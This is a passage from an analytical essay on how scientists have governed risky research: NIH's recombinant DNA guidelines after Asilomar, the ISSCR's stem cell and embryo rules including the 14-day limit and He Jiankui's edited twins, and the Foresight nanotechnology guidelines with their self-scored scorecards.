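Specialists in gut infections and bacterial genetics took up the first worry at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts, wrote to Fredrickson that they agreed K-12 could not be converted into an epidemic pathogen by inserting DNA into it. Critics answered that this conclusion concerned epidemics and did less to settle whether the bacteria might make a laboratory worker ill or pass their plasmids to a hardier strain. In January 1978 virologists meeting at Ascot, England, considered the second worry. They judged that viral DNA cloned in K-12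 was less hazardous than the complete virus, which laboratories were already handling.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led an experiment to test this, published in 1979. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened K-12 bacteria. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Injecting a phage that carried two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect some mice, but far less readily than the virus itself did. The experiment was more informative than a few years without accidents because it deliberately exposed animals to the hazard people feared, though it tested only one virus in one species.

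NIH made major revisions to the guidelines in 1978 and 1980. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, about 85% of permitted experiments could then be done at the lowest levels of physical and biological containment. In 1976, every permitted experiment had needed review by a local committee and by NIH before it could start. From November 1980, about 97% needed no registration with NIH, and fewer than 15% needed a local committee's approval in advance.

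Scheffler, citing the historian Charles Weiner, links the relaxation to the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation. That enthusiasm can't explain most of the relaxation, because both major revisions came before Reagan took office in January 1981.

NIH lost some useful checks when it loosened its oversight. Its advisory committee, the RAC, had once turned down an application that failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. A member who knew the species had noticed the omission. The 1980 revision also abolished a certificate that institutions had filed for the riskiest 15 to 20% of experiments, which had let NIH see whether local committees were interpreting the rules consistently.

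The strict version of the rules had also delayed some American work. While NIH prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained a head start of about a year, and some American drug companies had to wait for better containment facilities.

### Companies that nobody could punish

In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the guidelines compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, including private companies. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, preferred a voluntary scheme, which NIH adopted in January 1980. Companies could register their projects and receive some protection for trade secrets. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee seemed to approve projects it had no authority over. The committee also reviewed plans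 for industrial production for more than a year before it gained an expert in fermentation.

The companies nevertheless had good reasons to comply. If someone fell ill and sued, a court would probably use the guidelines to decide whether the firm had been negligent. Breaking them might also revive the bills in Congress. And the precautions for large-scale work resembled what drug manufacturers already did to keep their products clean, so a company would have saved little by skipping them.

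Grace concludes that companies apparently always followed the guidelines, and did so more rigorously than most universities because they had more to spend on safety. The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious about compliance in general. It knew of three violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health, but noted that so few reports could mean either that scientists were following the rules or that violations were going undetected. Janet Hopson, a science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976, found that among the younger researchers it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." One laboratory is weak evidence, but her account helps correct histories based mainly on the recollections of senior scientists.

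### The committee fades and the guidelines survive

The committee that wrote the original guidelines had only one nonscientist. In late 1978 Califano reorganised it so that at least six of its members, out of a maximum of 25, would be experts in fields such as law, public policy, the environment and public health, but it remained mostly technical.

The NIH committee later reviewed trials of gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients. According to the journalist Melinda Young, NIH gave the committee more power to protect participants after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in one of these trials in 1999. The committee's role then narrowed to unusual cases, and RAPS (2018), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the committee had reviewed only three of the 275 trial plans submitted under that system. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews, renamed the committee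 and broadened its job to advising on emerging biotechnologies.

The guidelines lasted longer, but in September 2025 NIH announced an overhaul of its biosafety rules (NIH, 2025), and in August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace them. Whether the existing rules apply to an experiment depends on how the organism was made. The draft policy, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would also cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can spread disease) and natural microbes that cause human disease. It would let a single member of the local committee approve some routine gene splicing, and it would no longer cover engineered plants. Research on an ordinary pathogen could therefore face closer scrutiny than much of the work that alarmed people in 1974.

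NIH's means of enforcement would hardly change. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to follow the policy in all its biomedical research, whoever funds it, but NIH would only encourage a company that takes none to do so. The campaign group Biosafety Now had asked for legally binding rules for everyone, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026).

The government has taken a harder line on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. A July 2026 federal policy, issued under a presidential executive order, prohibits it. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, projects the agency has identified as potentially in this category remain paused until it sets its own requirements. The White House initiated the ban, and scientists have to respond to it although they did not write it.

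NIH accepted comments on its draft policy until 19 October 2026 and planned to publish the final version that autumn (NIH, 2026). The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the 1976 guidelines, much amended, will still govern laboratories into 2027.

### What the rules achieved

Grace finds that the scientists met their immediate aims, including keeping the pause and getting guidelines that NIH could loosen as evidence came in. On the outcome scale, this is strong evidence of adoption and fairly strong evidence of changed practice. It is weaker evidence of reduced harm, because Grace judges that the new dangers the scientists set out to prevent were "close to non-existent."

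Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but the special strains of *E. coli* turned out to be less crippled than people believed. This mattered because NIH had counted on the bacteria's poor survival to make up for the limits of physical containment.

Grace also points out that the value of a precaution depends on what it is meant to prevent. Suppose dangerous organisms have a chance $q$ of causing an outbreak each month, and better procedures cut this to $q/2$. If an outbreak gives people a stomach ache, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches over the years. If the first outbreak destroys civilisation, they only lengthen the expected wait from $1/q$ months to $2/q$, which is about one extra month when $q$ is close to one. Rules that are good enough for an ordinary laboratory hazard could therefore be almost useless against an extreme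 one.

The clearest benefit of the rules was probably safer laboratory work in general, which had little to do with recombinant DNA. Fredrickson writes that before the rules, molecular biologists handled viruses on open benches and drew up cultures by mouth, with a plug of cotton in the pipette for protection, while centrifuges gave off a mist of *E. coli*. Many had come from other sciences and had little training with germs. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church regard the improvement in physical safety as one of Asilomar's most important consequences. It would have protected people from germs already known to be dangerous, although infection rates from before and after the rules would be better evidence than their recollections.

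Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) give a more enthusiastic verdict in *Self-Regulation of Science*. They argue that the history of the first NIH guidelines shows that scientists can regulate themselves, and they count four decades of success. Accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014 had added to doubts about self-regulation. Baskin and colleagues credit researchers who were willing to pause exciting work and talk openly with other disciplines, journalists and the public.

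Baskin and colleagues are persuasive about what the scientists contributed, since NIH could not have written workable rules so quickly without them. But the term "self-regulation" overstates the scientists' independence, because a federal agency could cut off a laboratory's money. Baskin and colleagues also say that nobody has since matched the openness of the 1970s scientists. If so, the case shows that such an arrangement is possible but gives little reason to expect it elsewhere.

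### What the 1975 meeting left out

Critics describe that openness less favourably. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the meeting. Krimsky complained that the participants considered the hazards of experiments they wanted to do but ignored commercial uses and misuse. The historian Susan Wright emphasised that the controversy ended with no federal law and with scientists still in charge of oversight.

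One working group did warn of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. Many people thought the recent Biological Weapons Convention had settled the subject. But Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had just started a secret weapons programme that involved members of its Asilomar delegation. A longer discussion in California probably would not have stopped a government prepared to violate a treaty it had signed. Baltimore has suggested that the attention to recombinant DNA may have distracted people from natural germs, which he still considers the more promising weapons.

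The scientists' silence about money is harder to excuse. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. People deciding whether research should resume would surely have wanted to know that two of the universities involved hoped to profit from it, even though the patent did not make the safety advice wrong.

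The activist group Science for the People raised the issue of human genetic engineering in *Dealing With Experts*, asking who would decide when an ordinary human difference became a genetic "defect". NIH said its policies dealt with safety, not with the possible alteration of human heredity. No federal review of the subject appeared until 1982, when the President's Commission published *Splicing Life*. The commission undertook the review after Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter.

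Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha raise a broader objection in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015). They argue that by deciding which risks deserve attention, scientists settle in advance much of what the public might want to debate, so the public can comment only on an agenda set by others.

The critics also question the scientists' motives. Grace reports that one working group disagreed with the final recommendations and that the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Krimsky suspected they feared that a show of disagreement would invite outsiders to take control. Self-interest could also be unconscious. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack, whose telephone call started the affair, admitted he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had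 been at stake.

### Was the narrow agenda necessary?

Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. A nonscientist who took part in 1975 brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar twenty-five years later and found that they broadly agreed. But in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project), this participant also concluded that a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to decide the wider issues.

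The 2025 meeting at Asilomar is a rough test of Berg and Baltimore's explanation, since its organisers invited a much more varied group and let it discuss almost everything. Cobb, who attended, says it soon became clear that the participants could not agree on even one position document for each of five themes. They instead published 27 non-binding statements, each of which needed the backing of only a tenth of the attendees. This fits the explanation, but the meetings also differed in other ways. In 1975 the participants had a pause they wanted to end, and an NIH committee was waiting to use their advice.

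Cambridge is a better test, because the city's review board combined a narrow question with a broad membership. The board said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside its task and considered only whether the research would endanger residents. Its members reached agreement, though most were not scientists, and the council turned their advice into law. So Berg and Baltimore are probably right that a narrow question makes agreement easier, which is a fair reason for leaving human genetic engineering for another occasion. But it does not justify leaving out the public. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor safety training and a lack of occupational health services and clean places to eat, all of which would have fitted into a meeting about laboratory safety.

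## Stem cells and embryos: the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research

Biologists obtain human embryonic stem cells from embryos that are five or six days old. The cells can multiply indefinitely in culture and turn into any type of cell in the body, so they are useful for studying disease and perhaps for replacing damaged tissue. Obtaining them usually destroys the embryo. Anyone who thinks an embryo deserves the same protection as a person will object to that however safe the laboratory is, so this field's rules have dealt much more with which experiments are acceptable than with accidents.

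In the United States, the same objection led to the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a budget clause that prohibits federal funding of research on human embryos, so the NIH cannot enforce rules on this research through its funding. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that states and private institutions can still fund it. Guidelines from the National Academies and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) then govern the work.

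Leonard Zon, an American stem cell biologist, founded ISSCR in the early 2000s. He did so because scientists had no organised international forum for discussing results and ethics, according to *100 plus years of stem cell research*. ISSCR now has nearly 5,000 members from more than 80 countries. It has kept revising its own rules for twenty years, unlike the organisers of Asilomar, who handed their advice to NIH within months.

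### Four editions

The first edition of the guidelines, in 2006, covered embryonic stem cells. In it, the society asked institutions to send sensitive experiments to a special oversight committee, as the National Academies had proposed a year earlier. In 2016 the society extended the guidelines to human embryo research in general, including genome editing, even when no stem cells were to be derived. The 2021 edition dealt at length with embryo models, which are embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, and with eggs and sperm grown the same way. In 2025 the society revised only the sections on embryo models and left the rest of the 2021 text unchanged (ISSCR, 2025).

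In ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), the society sorts experiments into five categories:

- 1A: exempt from special review, such as routine work with existing stem cell lines.
- 1B: reportable to an oversight committee, which normally takes no further action.
- 2: allowed only if the committee approves. This includes all research on human embryos donated by fertility patients.
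- 3A: not permitted for now, because the work is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues.
- 3B: prohibited, such as putting a human embryo into an animal's uterus.

*Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the society drafted its 2021 rules on embryos. A working group of eleven scientists and ethicists debated for 14 months and reached its recommendations by consensus. The full guidelines task force then reviewed them, followed by the society's board, its ethics committee, an invited group of regulatory and ethics experts, and outside peer reviewers. The board gave final approval in December 2020, and the society published the guidelines in May 2021.

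This process was far more careful than the four-day meeting at Asilomar, but outsiders could only advise. Some members of the working group also had a direct interest in the result, because their own research subjects were on the agenda. Ali Brivanlou's laboratory had grown human embryos for almost two weeks, Nicolas Rivron had made embryo models from mouse cells, and Mitinori Saitou had helped pioneer the making of eggs and sperm from stem cells.

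### Who makes the guidelines stick

The ISSCR cannot fine a laboratory or cancel its grant. *Stem Cell Research Funding Policies and Dynamic Innovation*, a 2014 survey of funders' policies, describes such societies' power as limited to "legitimacy pressures", meaning they can propose standards and make it embarrassing to ignore them. The ISSCR designed its first guidelines so that funders could write them into grant conditions.

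An oversight committee usually enforces the guidelines. ISSCR wants each committee to include scientists who are not involved in the project, ethicists, people who know the local law, and community members who do not work for the institution. The committee is supposed to ask whether the experiment has scientific merit, whether the researchers are competent to do it, and why it needs human rather than animal embryos. It can refuse permission and must keep monitoring work it approves. In Britain a national regulator can do this job, but in many other places the committee belongs to the university that employs the researcher. The biosafety committees that NIH set up in 1976 have the same weakness.

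National rules provide the clearest evidence of adoption. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026) reports that France has adapted and implemented ISSCR's recommendations, and that official bodies in Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain have made related proposals. Several of its authors also helped write the ISSCR guidelines. Other countries have set their own rules. *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* (Yui, Muto and colleagues, 2022) examines the 2021 edition alongside Japan's regulations, which are relatively complex and impose different conditions.

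Laboratory practice is harder to check. Since October 2023, the society's journal, *Stem Cell Reports*, has required authors working with human stem cells to fill in a checklist. The checklist comes from a separate ISSCR document on the quality of experiments, so it does not show whether researchers follow the ethical rules, but it does show what can happen to a requirement that nobody checks closely. Rossant (2026), the journal's editor, reports in *Enhancing rigor and reproducibility* that a survey of a small sample found many checklists incomplete and the corresponding information missing from the papers. Editors had only scanned the forms and had not passed them to reviewers. Rossant announced that reviewers would see them from April 2026.

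### Fourteen days

The field's best-known rule requires scientists to stop growing a human embryo in the laboratory 14 days after fertilisation or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a groove that marks the future body's main axis. Before the streak appears, the nervous system has not begun to form, and the embryo can still split into twins, which some people take to mean that it is not yet a single individual.

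Government advisers devised this limit. Martinez Arias and colleagues trace it to a 1979 proposal from the US health department, which was responding to the invention of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock gave it its familiar form in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The ISSCR later added it to its guidelines. Clark and colleagues call the choice of day "somewhat arbitrary", but it was a workable compromise between people with very different beliefs about embryos and allowed some research to go ahead.

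For decades the 14-day rule did not limit experiments, because embryos in culture died after about a week. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for almost two weeks. One team, in Cambridge, England, would have committed a crime by continuing much longer. The other, Brivanlou's team at Rockefeller University in New York, also stopped, although no federal law set a limit there. This is probably the best evidence that scientists have obeyed the rule where no law required it, but nobody knows how much longer those embryos would have lived.

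Three years later, other researchers grew monkey embryos for about 20 days, so it seemed likely that somebody would soon be able to grow a human embryo past the limit. Most members of ISSCR's working group wanted to extend the limit and some disagreed, but eventually all of them accepted taking the growth of embryos past the limit off the list of prohibited activities.

The members in favour argued that many pregnancies fail and some defects of the heart and spinal cord begin in the third and fourth weeks, a period scientists can hardly observe. To see the relevant organs form, scientists would need to grow embryos to between day 26 and day 30. They could also use a few real embryos at that stage to check whether models grown from stem cells were accurate, and accurate models could then replace embryos in most experiments. IVF patients would donate the embryos, which would otherwise be destroyed.

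Those who favored waiting argued that scientists had only just become able to study the second week and still had plenty to learn from it. They also argued that scientists should tell the public what the original compromise had produced, including any benefit to patients, before asking for a new one.

Under the 2021 edition, a committee may consider a proposal to grow embryos beyond 14 days only if there is "broad public support" in that jurisdiction and local law permits it. The committee must then decide whether the scientific aim justifies the extra time, and must keep the number of embryos to a minimum. The society also asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions.

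### Did the society move the line when researchers reached it?

Scientific American reported that the society had "torn up" a decades-old limit. A more careful commentary from the Royal Society of Canada agreed that the public should debate the rule, but argued that there was no legitimate reason to remove it before that debate, which might favour keeping or even shortening the limit. It also warned that countries with no law on the subject could become havens for controversial experiments.

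Members of the ISSCR task force replied that they had not authorised anything. According to Live Science's *Influential panel recommends removing '14-day rule' on lab-grown embryos*, the biologist Kathy Niakan called the change "not a green light" and said that going past 14 days would be irresponsible, and in many places illegal. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the task force, told The Independent that the rules had been relaxed but not abandoned. Clark and colleagues add that the society reviews its guidelines only about every five years, so if it had waited, the science might have overtaken the discussion.

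This reply is convincing for Britain, where the law did not change. It is weaker for privately funded research in the United States, where the limit depended mainly on guidelines. The society also never explained how a committee should recognise broad public support, or who should certify it. The order of events also counts against the scientists, because they endorsed the rule when it was impossible to break, then stopped treating it as a prohibition five years after their experiments came close to the limit.

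So far the change has had no visible effect on practice. Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026) still put the furthest human embryo cultures at day 14. But the public discussion has begun. A committee of the Dutch Health Council has recommended supervised research beyond the limit, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considers what the next revision of French bioethics law might change. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* invited members of the public to use interactive exhibits and consider several ways of governing embryo research. The British law remains in force in the meantime, so discussion is preceding any change to it, as the Canadian commentary had wanted.

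### Embryo models

Under suitable conditions, stem cells arrange themselves into structures that resemble part or nearly all of an early embryo. Scientists can make these structures in large numbers without eggs or sperm. A blastoid, for example, resembles the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the uterus. A gastruloid resembles part of the embryo at a later stage, when the body plan appears, but lacks the tissues that would form a placenta.

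In 2021 the ISSCR set rules for embryo models made from stem cells, according to what the models contained. An "integrated" model had both the embryo's own tissue and the supporting tissues, so it might one day develop further, and it needed full review. Scientists only had to report "non-integrated" models. The 14-day rule did not apply to either kind, because the society did not regard them as embryos.

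The distinction between integrated and non-integrated models lasted four years. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) explains that laboratories had begun making models that skip the blastocyst stage and become highly organised without all the supporting tissues. A model could therefore become more like an embryo and still count as non-integrated. Committees, journals and scientists were struggling to decide which category applied.

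The 2025 edition requires review of every model that has an organised three-dimensional structure and is meant to resemble an embryo. Simpler models get lighter review. Researchers have to explain why they cannot use a less complex model, and agree on a time limit linked to the stage of development they want to study. Flat models, which scientists previously had to report, are now exempt. The society also prohibited attempts to grow a model to viability in an artificial womb, for any purpose, because some companies and other groups had raised the possibility.

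| Research | 2016 edition | 2021 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a human embryo past 14 days | Prohibited | Possible after review, if the public and local law support it | Unchanged |
| Organised 3D embryo models | Review or prohibition, depending partly on whether the model could become an organism | Review if integrated, otherwise report only | Review for all |
| Starting a pregnancy with a genome-edited embryo | Prohibited | "Currently not permitted" | Unchanged |

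These changes mostly tighten the society's rules, so it does not only loosen them. The charity PET points out in *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models bans ectogenesis* that the new approach is consistent with a British code of practice that PET had already published with the group Cambridge Reproduction. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the code informed their work.

Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, find several gaps in the guidelines. Committees generally review one project at a time. A laboratory could develop a placenta-like tissue in one project and a model of the uterus lining in another, both exempt, and the committee might not hear of the plan to combine them with an embryo model until late. Lewis and Holm want researchers to consult the committee as soon as they plan such a step. They also complain that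 the society does not say which of its ethical principles rules out open-ended experiments. If a model is not equivalent to an embryo, as ISSCR maintains, the society needs to explain why nobody may grow one indefinitely.

Some governments have instead set fixed limits on how far embryo models may develop. According to Martinez Arias and colleagues, France allows integrated models to reach the equivalent of a 28-day embryo, while Australian law treats blastoids as embryos and limits them to 14 days. An inspector can check a fixed limit more easily than a committee's judgment about an experiment's aims.

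### The summits and the first edited children

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, made it a practical possibility after 2012. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese national science academies held a summit on it in Washington. David Baltimore, who helped organise Asilomar, chaired the committee that wrote the closing statement.

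The committee supported laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the particular use was appropriate. No funder or regulator was waiting to turn this into a rule, whereas NIH had been in 1975. ISSCR's 2016 guidelines were similar to the committee's position.

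In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in secret. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. According to NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), scientists condemned the births as reckless, partly because CRISPR was so new. The announcement came just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, where He defended the experiment on stage. Baltimore told the audience that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

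The work was less secret than it first appeared, because He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected. Matthew Porteus of Stanford tried to talk him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April and replied that He was putting the child's health at risk. Stanford later investigated its researchers and concluded that they had taken no part in the work and had expressed serious concerns to He. None of these scientists spoke out publicly. Private criticism had worked on Paul Berg in 1971, but it depends on the recipient's willingness to listen.

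It was also unclear whom they should have told. The World Health Organization set up an advisory committee on genome editing in late 2018, and in 2021 the committee recommended a confidential way to report unethical or illegal experiments.

The profession's penalties affected He's reputation and publications. The summit organisers called the experiment irresponsible, no major journal published the paper describing it, and *The CRISPR Journal* retracted his essay on the ethics of editing embryos. His university dismissed him in January 2019, but it was a public university and did so on the day provincial investigators announced their preliminary findings.

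The Chinese state imposed the heavier punishment. He Jiankui served three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The court also fined him three million yuan and convicted two colleagues. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden this use of edited embryos since 2003 but carried little penalty. In 2021 China amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos specifically.

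In its closing statement, the Hong Kong summit's committee condemned He but also said it was time to define a responsible route to clinical trials. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called instead for a moratorium of perhaps five years while governments decided what to allow. An international commission published a possible route in 2020, but nobody could yet meet its conditions. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

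In 2021, the ISSCR moved heritable genome editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that some critics thought this prepared the way for such editing. Scientists were not allowed to do it under either label, but the new one implies that it may be permitted once the technique is safe enough.

### A ten-year moratorium and the companies

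In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. They could not enforce it either. Their members use gene editing to treat existing patients, whose children do not inherit the changes, so the three groups have a commercial as well as an ethical reason to keep embryo editing from damaging the technology's reputation.

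That August, NPR (2025) reported on the first company to announce plans to work towards gene-edited babies. Its co-founder, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, promised to proceed openly. The company, later called Manhattan Genomics, recruited a well-known IVF doctor and two reproductive biologists from a major primate research centre as scientific contributors, so at least some specialists were willing to be associated with it. Undark (2026) names two more startups with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and Tie blamed a conflict between the founders.

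Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it will correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases and will work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the company hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. It can do much of this work within ISSCR's guidelines, which allow scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory if a qualified committee approves. The guidelines forbid only the next step, starting a pregnancy.

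A company with private investors doesn't need a federal grant or a journal's approval, so the main obstacle to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States is the law. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such applications, through a budget clause that it has to keep renewing. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment could end the ban.

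## Nanotechnology: the Foresight Guidelines and the Royal Society review

People use "nanotechnology" for two subjects that have little in common except their tiny scale. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few atoms across. Nanomaterials are substances whose particles or fibres measure less than about 100 nanometres, and companies already put them in sunscreens, coatings and electronics. Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build products with machines that place molecules precisely. Its supporters wrote safety rules for it before anyone had built such a machine.

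The worry about nanomaterials is toxicity. Grinding a substance more finely exposes more of the surface that reacts with living tissue. For round particles of diameter $d$ and density $\rho$, the surface area per gram is $6/(\rho d)$, so a gram of particles 20 nanometres wide has 100 times the surface area of a gram of particles 2,000 nanometres wide. Small particles can also travel deep into the lungs, and some may cross from the blood into the brain.

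With molecular manufacturing, the worry is that a machine able to copy itself might escape and keep going. The engineer Eric Drexler described this in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and it became known as "grey goo". He imagined a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours there have been 36 doublings, and

$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

machines. In less than two days, if they found enough material, they would outweigh the Earth. On these assumptions a single escape could be a catastrophe, which is a good reason to think about safeguards early. But it also meant writing rules for laboratories that did not yet exist.

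### A weekend in Monterey

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. On 19–21 February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research foundation. The twelve participants included Drexler, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. At least four participants held positions at one of the sponsors. The group was far smaller than the one at Asilomar, where many participants had experiments at stake. It could therefore agree more easily, but its agreement committed fewer people.

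*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006), the sixth version, includes a history of the text. Neil Jacobstein chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and did much of the rewriting. The participants were still debating whether their draft was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* in April 2000 about the dangers of self-replicating technologies. Foresight invited Joy to its next discussion and took up his suggestion that developers should have to carry insurance. The first public version came out that June.

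The Foresight Institute turned the guidelines into scorecards in 2004 and released version 6 in April 2006. It announced that one of its associates was to address a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology the morning of the release. It has not published a new version since.

### Machines that starve outside the laboratory

The central rule in the June 2000 text, which the Foresight Institute numbered 3.7, was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The authors suggested several ways to build this in:

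- Make the machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- Send the instructions for copying by broadcast, so that a machine out of range cannot reproduce.
- Encrypt any instructions the machine carries, so that a copying error scrambles the whole plan.
- Program the machine to stop working after a certain date.

Needing the vitamin would limit how many copies the machines could make. If each copy needs one unit and the laboratory has a million units, there can be at most a million copies, however fast the machines work. NIH's weakened bacteria of 1976 relied on a similar idea. Encryption is meant to stop the machines from evolving. Living things evolve because a small error in their DNA often leaves a working organism that is slightly different. If one error turns the entire encrypted plan into nonsense, the faulty machine cannot build anything, so there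 are no variants for natural selection to act on.

These are sensible engineering ideas, but nobody could test them because Foresight had no machines to test them on. NIH, by contrast, could set a survival limit for its weakened bacteria, and a biologist could check it by growing the bacteria and counting the survivors.

The later versions moved away from replicators. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that a factory of specialised tiny tools could make products, including more tools, without a general-purpose machine that copies itself. Version 4 accordingly told developers to leave self-replicating machines out of their manufacturing designs and to use them for other purposes only in "approved and controlled circumstances". Jacobstein's version 6 focused on *autonomous* replicators, which contain both the machinery and the instructions to copy themselves. He thought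 several layers of controls could make other replicating systems safe, and that such systems might be needed to defend against hostile ones.

By then the main prohibition required developers to give up very little, because the field's own theorists thought autonomous replicators were unnecessary. It was easy to agree to, so agreement is poor evidence that anyone was restraining themselves.

### Scoring a nanotube factory

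In version 4 of its guidelines, the Foresight Institute divided its advice into three scorecards, worth up to 40 points for nanotechnology professionals, 40 for companies and 55 for governments. Everyone scored themselves on each item, from 0 for no compliance to 5 for high compliance.

Suppose that in 2004 a company makes carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow carbon fibres, to strengthen tennis rackets. Its workers handle the loose powder without masks or special ventilation. The first of the eight items on the industry scorecard covers self-regulation suited to the product's risks, with nanotube dust as the example. Scoring itself honestly, the company gives itself a 1 on this item.

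Two more items are about avoiding self-replicating machines. The company has none, so it gets 5 for each. The other five cover matters such as encrypting the instructions for molecular manufacturing devices, keeping audit trails for them and making replicators incapable of evolution. None of this applies to a nanotube factory, and Foresight did not explain how to score an item that does not apply. If the company gives itself full marks for these, its total is

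$$1 + (2 \times 5) + (5 \times 5) = 36$$

out of 40. If it gives itself zero, the total is 11. In either case the workers are still breathing the dust, which was the only real hazard in the building.

A company that scored 11 faced no consequences, since there was no pass mark and nobody it had to report to. The rewards and penalties Foresight had in mind were on the government scorecard. Companies that certified their compliance would get insurance discounts, and those that refused would face a "substantial competitive disadvantage" in research funding and access to designs. Governments also scored themselves, so one that provided neither would only have to give itself a low score.

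Foresight presented the scorecards as a step from loose recommendations towards self-assessment, not as enforcement. It hoped that later versions would be specific enough to support legal rules, with inspections and penalties. It took the NIH Guidelines as its precedent, but a funder had backed those from the start.

### Looking for an adopter

The Monterey participants knew they needed a gatekeeper. According to Jacobstein, they wanted organisations that sponsored nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt the guidelines. The 2004 version stated the same goal. By 2006 Jacobstein had added an admission that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation of industry "made acceptance difficult."

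No research funder appears to have adopted the guidelines. Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build molecular machines, came closest to being an early adopter. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Zyvex's chief executive, James Von Ehr, supported the guidelines and urged grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to demand a pledge of adherence before funding advanced work. He was right that the guidelines lacked this backing from funders. But two of Zyvex's senior scientists, Merkle and Robert Freitas, had helped write the guidelines, so his endorsement did not show that they could win support from outsiders.

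In one case, engineers tried to keep their designs for self-replicating machines consistent with the guidelines. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) cites their work, a 2004 study by the defence company General Dynamics for NASA. They chose low-voltage electricity as the power source, for example, instead of sunlight or the chemical fuel that living cells use, so that an escaped machine would have no source of power. The machines existed only as drawings and simulations, and the study's lead researcher had written for Foresight before.

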